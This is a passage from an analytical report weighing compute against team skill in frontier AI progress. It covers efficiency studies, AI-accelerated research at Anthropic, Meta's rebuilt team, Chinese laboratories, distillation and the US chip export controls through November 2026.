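The period effect, the paper's measure of shared progress, captures whatever let all developers do better over time with the same compute. The developer effect measures developer-specific efficiency, with small developers as the baseline. The paper estimates a separate effect for each of ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It attributes any remaining difference in performance to the individual model.

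Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into an equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. The period effect for models from July 2024 onward is 0.692, and 0.692/0.789 is about 0.88. Shared progress since the year to September 2023 therefore had the same effect as using 10^0.88, or about 7.5, times more compute. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. These factors are relative to small developers, many of them nonprofits, so the paper's finding that some developers are up to 61 times more efficient than others is a comparison with that group. Microsoft is about 26 times more efficient than DeepSeek on this measure.

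Models from the same company differ almost as widely. After adjusting for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so knowing which team built a model leaves much of the variation unexplained. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and differences specific to individual models explain 47%. Shared progress and the developer account for the rest. The developer's share ranges from 14% to 34%, depending on which models are sampled.

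### The best models and the smallest ones

Mertens and colleagues calculated the paper's headline figure for the frontier differently. They took the best model from the start of their data and the best from the end, and used the equation to split the improvement into its parts. They then did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

| Source of the change, in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
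|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement at the frontier. Its share of each model's performance rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5, which the paper summarizes as 80–90%. In the second comparison, compute falls 50-fold while the score barely changes, and shared progress and the developer contribute about equally to offsetting the reduction in compute. When small developers are included, compute falls close to 8,000-fold.

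These results are compatible because the same equation applies to both, with different amounts. Compute at the top grew nearly 5,000-fold in two years, which far outweighs a factor of 7.5. The second comparison holds the score almost constant, so only efficiency could have improved.

A 61-fold advantage would still be enormous at the frontier, equal to about two and a half years of growth in training compute at a fivefold increase per year. The study finds advantages of that size at Microsoft and Nvidia, and there is weak evidence that developers who concentrate on small models appear more efficient. Nobody has shown that one frontier laboratory has a lead that large over another.

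### How firm the frontier result is

The frontier comparison depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which is uncertain because OpenAI has not published it. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2 at the same slope, but it is still by far the largest contribution.

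Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The best model is then DeepSeek V3, with compute contributing 1.5 and shared progress 0.7. The components don't add up to the total printed under them, so the exact values are uncertain, but shared progress clearly looks more important than in the main result.

The slope is another weak point in the 80–90% estimate. Tenfold more compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds among the 61 larger models from major developers, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. If 0.47 applied all the way from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, and shared progress for 0.8, equivalent to about 50 times more compute. (This recalculation is not in the paper.) Inaccurate compute figures may explain part of the lower slope, because random errors in an input make its effect look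 weaker. Even so, it is safer to conclude that compute explains most of the rise than that it explains 80–90%.

The estimated developer effects are almost uninformative for the laboratories that matter most here. The central estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the 95% interval runs from roughly a fifth as efficient to 550 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are just as imprecise. The study therefore can't rule out a large difference in skill between frontier laboratories.

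### What a developer effect measures

By the paper's definition, a developer effect includes fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, engineering and "teacher models" (stronger models that a developer distills into smaller ones), so it is not a measure of staff quality. The compute estimate covers only the small model's own training. A company that already has a powerful teacher will therefore look efficient, and some of what the equation counts as the developer's skill is compute used earlier to train the teacher.

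The equation can also understate the team's effect, because skilled teams attract capital. Suppose investors give a talented team ten times as much money as its rivals, and the team spends it on ten times as much compute. The equation attributes the better model to compute, even though the team's talent brought in the money for it. This indirect effect of talent matters for predicting which laboratory will lead. It matters less to a government considering an input control, since withholding chips has the same direct effect however the team got its money.

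The developer effects are also averages over two and a half years, so they can miss a lead of only a few months. Such leads seem to be common. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Once rivals have copied a method, it becomes part of shared progress in the equation, even if one team invented it.

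Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Adding ten of them back made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, before AI took on much of the work of AI research. MMLU-Pro measures only the results of skill at building models. No comparable dataset exists for safety skill, so these percentages can't show whether the team matters more than its resources for safety.

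### Whether researchers can replace chips

The equation takes each developer's compute as given. A government that restricts compute also needs to know what a laboratory would do next, and in particular whether it could make up the loss by hiring. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this. They describe algorithmic progress with a production function:

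rate of improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of existing methods, K is research compute and L is the number of researchers. φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, λ allows for duplicated work, and θ is a scaling constant. F is research effort, which combines the two inputs:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. The table shows how much depends on σ. It weights the two inputs equally, which is an illustrative assumption and not an estimate from the paper.

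| Elasticity σ | Research effort with a tenth of the compute | Research effort with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% of the original | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Near 0 | 10% | No change |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assumed that laboratories buy the cheapest mix of inputs that meets their needs. Under that assumption, the ratio of compute to staff should respond to relative prices, and σ measures how strongly it responds. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute quite easily.

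The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory has the compute to run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers do not help without more experiments.

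The answers differ because they depend on which price is used, and the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computation became far cheaper, and laboratories bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computation for labor. A single near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew so fast. Laboratories paid for these experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

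The second specification is more realistic about how laboratories work, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This gives every laboratory the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, although that number is supposed to vary. Denain and Wu estimate a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs taking only 9.6% of its spending on R&D compute. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio is constant, but if it has changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

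The second specification also implies, oddly, that a chip rule could take away 90% of a laboratory's chips without slowing the improvement of its methods. The laboratory could make both its experiments and its largest model 90% smaller and still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, although it would be applying its methods to a much smaller model.

Neither specification can show whether a better team outperforms a bigger one, because both treat all researchers as identical. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this simplification in growth models generally. He finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as the standard model implies. If he is right, a few exceptional people may be as hard to replace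 as chips.

### What laboratories could publish

Whitfill and Wu later joined a larger group that listed the data needed to settle such questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in the data on nearly every important quantity that only the laboratories can fill.

| Quantity | What researchers have | What laboratories could publish |
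|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from threefold to tenfold | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total headcount, growing two- to threefold a year | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Experimental compute | Rough shares for a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI models that help with research | Nothing | Spending by research area over time |
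| How easily researchers replace compute | Whitfill and Wu's two answers | Results of internal experiments |

The best experiment would randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their results, though Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A legislature could require that survey in a disclosure law at almost no cost to the developer. Even rough answers would be better evidence than the 27 observations.

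### How much compute a new method takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the same problem by looking at individual innovations. He listed 36 that were used in the initial training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

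Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at 35% of peak speed could repeat them in about 32 hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations, though some of those needed a lot of hardware for a short time to check that they worked across many chips.

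Barnett then estimated that a cap at the amount of compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the innovations. A limit of eight H100s per developer, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's fleet, would also have allowed about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

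His figures understate the compute needed in some ways and may overstate it in others. They leave out failed experiments and most later full-scale testing of methods, and Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that laboratories spend heavily on both. They also leave out the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But researchers under a cap would waste less, so they might need less compute than the original papers used.

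The compute used to develop innovations is also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, and it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier training in 2025.

A cap on compute can also reduce the value of an invention without preventing it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale. In its experiments with small models, the innovations that help at any scale together gave gains equivalent to up to 3.5 times the compute. Epoch AI describes an example of each kind. Layer normalization, which stabilizes training, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use.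 Multi-query attention, which saves memory, showed little benefit on the small models of 2019 but became crucial as models grew. A team limited to eight H100s could have invented multi-query attention without learning how useful it was.

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this pattern is general, with efficiency in initial training improving about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, Barnett's result is less discouraging for chip rules than it looks, because restricted laboratories would keep finding new methods but gain less from them.

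### When chips do the research

All of these studies treat researchers and compute as separate inputs. That was reasonable until about 2024, but a laboratory can now buy research labor by buying compute.

It is hard to measure how much this helps. Anthropic reported that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) worked out what that could mean for research under two assumptions, both consistent with the rise. If coding can't easily replace other research work, engineers must be coding at least 23 times faster and spending the time they save on other work, and research as a whole speeds up 2.75-fold. If coding can easily replace other work, they write only about 4.2 times as much code per hour but spend almost twice as many hours coding.

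METR later got much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

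This is weaker evidence for the team over its resources than it first appears. Progress doubled without any faster growth in training compute, but the AI assistants also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae explains that METR gave these answers little weight because staff put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. The benchmark index behind METR's own estimate may also exaggerate, since it covers tasks that are easy to check.

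Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If rivals lacked only chips, he presumably wouldn't worry about giving them a roadmap, so his explanation suggests that unpublished methods matter at the frontier. However, Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in secrecy.

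The assessment also shows a limit of studies that use only released models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, so a new version of the 809-model study could easily miss it.

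### Whether progress could continue without more chips

A chip limit would be much less effective if AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that acceleration is self-sustaining if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity boost from a model in spring 2026. Spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025, that comes to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the effect of each point appears to be growing.

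Tadepalli's result is closer to even odds of acceleration. He divides AI's contribution to research into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Acceleration needs both, and each must improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, human researchers become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

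He expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. For capability, the central estimate is 3.45, well above 1. For efficiency, he divides yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 in logarithmic terms) by growth in research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency improvements. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvements and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

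Neither ratio includes the size of the chip stock. In this model, halving a laboratory's chips halves its supply of automated research labor, which delays progress but doesn't change whether it eventually accelerates. An input control would therefore slow a developer but not stop it. However, Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's second specification is right, a shortage of near-frontier experiments would hold back a million automated researchers just as it holds back human ones.

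Automating research also makes a chip limit harder to avoid. If researchers can replace compute, a laboratory short of chips could once have hired more people, but when most of the additional research labor is AI, that labor needs chips too. More efficient models would still get more work from a fixed supply of chips, so Tadepalli's result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

Human skill still matters. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A small number of people still choose what to try, but their chips now do much more of the work. A rival that hired those people without matching their computing power would probably gain less than it would have a few years ago.

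## Unequal resources in practice: rich laboratories, small ones and the chip export controls

In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips and a disappointing model, so it replaced much of its AI team. Since 2022 the US government has done roughly the opposite to Chinese laboratories, cutting off some of their chips but leaving their teams alone. Neither case is a controlled experiment, but together they show more about the effects of money and skill than comparing laboratories that have both.

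### Meta buys a new team

Meta released its Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, in April 2025. They scored 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. A year later Meta's next model, Muse Spark, scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* in The Decoder.

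Between the two releases, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI group. AFP's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026) describes how he put Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. He then recruited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often personally and at great expense. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years, left. The new group spent nine months rebuilding its training methods. It designed Muse Spark to be small and fast, so a much larger training run probably does not explain the difference between the two releases.

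Meta has stayed near the front since then. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index in October 2026, two points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* still placed Meta ahead of every Chinese developer, although Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 on a revised version of the index.

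This is good evidence that the team matters, because Meta had the same owner and the same willingness to spend before and after. But part of the improvement has other explanations. The whole field progressed in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, which, unlike Llama 4, works through problems step by step before it answers. Shared progress raises every developer's score, so Meta's rank is more informative than its score. The recruits also presumably brought knowledge of their former employers' methods, and Meta kept adding chips and trained Muse Wonder in a new gigawatt-scale data center.

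But Meta hired the new team with the same wealth that had paid for its chips, and it was competitive again within about a year, so a regulator can't count on a rich laboratory staying badly staffed.

Other rich developers have also got less from their chips than rivals did. Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
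|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | SpaceXAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 for about the same score. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and this version of Grok 3 did not. Grok 4 does reason, but GPT-5 beat it a month later with about an eighth of its compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came within 2.4 points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

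Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. The later models could also draw on what the industry had learned since the earlier ones, and the table leaves out experimental compute. Even so, an error is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. A regulator who ranked these five models by training compute would have placed GPT-5, the most capable, third.

### Small teams with fewer chips

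DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivaled the best American ones and, by its own account, cost only $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The $6 million figure is believable, but only as the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 3.4×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. At 35% of peak speed, the run would take 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.4 million at a rent of $2 an hour. In the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 10% and 23% of spending on R&D compute. If DeepSeek was similar, it spent between $25 million and $60 million on R&D compute, before salaries.

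DeepSeek also had more hardware than the headline suggested. Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that it had acquired at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before any controls existed. Wang, then at Scale AI, guessed that it had about 50,000 H100s. That many chips could have repeated the final training run in a little over two days.

DeepSeek has a small team. Its headcount at the end of 2025 was a twentieth of Anthropic's, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

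How close this team has come to the frontier depends on the test. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's April 2026 model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the gap appeared to be about two months. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private programming test that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

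Moonshot is another small Chinese developer, with roughly 300 employees. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* lists Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's backers and cites a report that the company was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Intelligence Index. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) notes that K3 was ninth by September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in late November, 18 points below Fable 5.2.

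K3 was also weaker in some areas than in others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found it significantly worse than the most recent frontier models at hacking tasks.

People who follow the industry disagree about how Moonshot got so close. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports that the company credits two changes to the model's architecture, which it says turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as in Kimi K2. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* collects other views. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind thinks a shortage of chips forced the team to invent, as when it wrote its own software, Mooncake. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis agrees that a very talented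 small team made up for much of the deficit, but points out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

The White House alleges that Moonshot improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks distillation alone couldn't have produced K3's results. These explanations could all be partly true, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

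Safe Superintelligence takes the idea of a small, talented team further than either. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion with around 20 employees and no product, or about $150 million per employee. It had released no model by the end of 2025, so there were no results to compare with its funding and staff.

Sutskever argued in a 2025 interview that the gap in research compute between his company, Safe Superintelligence, and its larger rivals was smaller than it looked, because the rivals use so many of their chips to serve customers. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. Excluding the chips that served customers, Anthropic's compute cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Safe Superintelligence is better evidence that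 talent attracts capital than that a talented team doesn't need it.

### What distillation recovers

Much of the disagreement about Chinese laboratories is about distillation, which lets a team short of compute benefit from a richer team's training. The technique is often legitimate, as when developers distill their own large models into smaller ones (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). Chinese developers, however, have allegedly distilled American models in breach of the terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in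 The Business Times.

Those numbers don't show how much the copying helped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most explicit estimate, which comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's own experiments in distilling R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the one Epoch AI observes.

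The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk thinks that other ways of following the leader add to the 6.5 months. Followers can copy proven methods and buy training tasks for a fraction of what the leaders paid a few months earlier. Epoch AI also suggests that when one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others pursue it because they now know it is possible.

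*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation has been oversold. It grants that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but says they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of distillation keeps changing, because copying Claude helps most while Claude can do something no other model can, and less once many other models have the same skill.

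American companies are in effect testing these claims by making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests these measures cut the data distillers obtained by 90–99%. The Business Times' sources say the safeguards have slowed Moonshot and helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Moonshot has switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

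The protection has a gap in programming, the skill that most helps a laboratory automate its own research. When Claude works as a programming agent, its customers can see each action it takes, such as editing a file or running a test. A rival can collect those actions, run the tests to see which code works, and train on the successes without seeing the reasoning.

### Four years of chip rules

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just under the limit, including the H800, and gave Chinese buyers practically the same results. Swanson and Tobin report that officials took about a year to ban those too, and that Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime.

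The October 2023 rules closed that gap with a different limit. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the old limit was on how fast chips could exchange data, and the new one was on performance density, meaning computing power relative to a chip's size. The rules also expanded licensing to 43 countries, to catch chips that reached China through a third country.

The export controls didn't clearly cover renting, however. A Chinese company could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in a data center abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

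In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and caps for many other countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export law (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

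That summer, the US government also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, another chip it had designed for China. About $1 billion worth of banned chips had been smuggled into China since April, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

The rental gap stayed open until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule on remote access took effect. It applies to data centers anywhere in the world that give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the supplier or operator needs a license above that amount, even if the data center already has the chips. The rule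 also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

The threshold still allows some model training. Running at 35% of peak speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's in about six months. But they would be of little use for training a frontier model in 2026, and even less for the experiments that precede one.

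The rule may also change in practice because BIS could approve many applications. It will consider them case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

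Domestic chips are the remaining alternative. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calculates that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price. At that price, it would be a reasonable substitute if China could produce enough. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, as saying that the industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips, and Triolo expects 2027 to show whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

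### How far behind, and because of what

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the average, because American laboratories often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

Estimates differ on whether the gap between US and Chinese AI is narrowing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI saw the gap widening in the spring, while the Intelligence Index showed it roughly constant. In November, Tom's Hardware estimated that it could reach nine months.

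*China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index considered the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. A model with a small lead in score can still be several months ahead, especially on benchmarks that all the best models nearly solve. CAISI's mathematics results show how easily this happens.

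Chinese laboratories would have had fewer chips than American ones even without the export controls, so none of these figures measures how far the controls set China back. American companies raised more than 20 times China's disclosed total of private AI funding in 2025, according to Business Today, though state funding makes up some of the difference. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The 13 months in IFP's calculation are therefore the effect of having less compute for any reason, including a lack of money.

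The lag can be divided roughly between money and export controls. A 16-fold compute gap is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lag. If money alone would have left Chinese laboratories with a quarter of American compute, the controls account for the other two doublings, or about 6.5 months, before distillation recovers some of it. The quarter is illustrative because nobody knows what China would have bought without the controls, but only an extreme assumption would raise their effect from months to years.

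### Slowed by the controls, or close despite them

In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits export controls with defending the American lead. Anthropic has an interest in the controls because they hold back its competitors, but Chinese researchers describe the shortage in similar terms. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times more compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Qian adds that the shortage leaves researchers less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit Chinese scientists from the United States. If so, the controls weaken the teams as well, and the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of compute.

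The shortage has also made it harder for companies to serve customers. In 2025 Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K2 ran very slowly, and Mint reports that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid the same problem. If companies lose revenue as a result, they have less money for the next training run.

The most specific evidence of delay comes from Moonshot's reaction to the November rule. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, in the report The Business Times carried, that Moonshot expects the usual six-month gap between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. The person said computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

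The forecast was described anonymously and assumes a complete cutoff. Existing data center operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe, where the new rule also applies. The forecast is at least consistent with IFP's estimate. An extra six months corresponds to about two halvings of compute, or a loss of roughly three-quarters, which is plausible for a company that trains on rented chips and prefers overseas suppliers.

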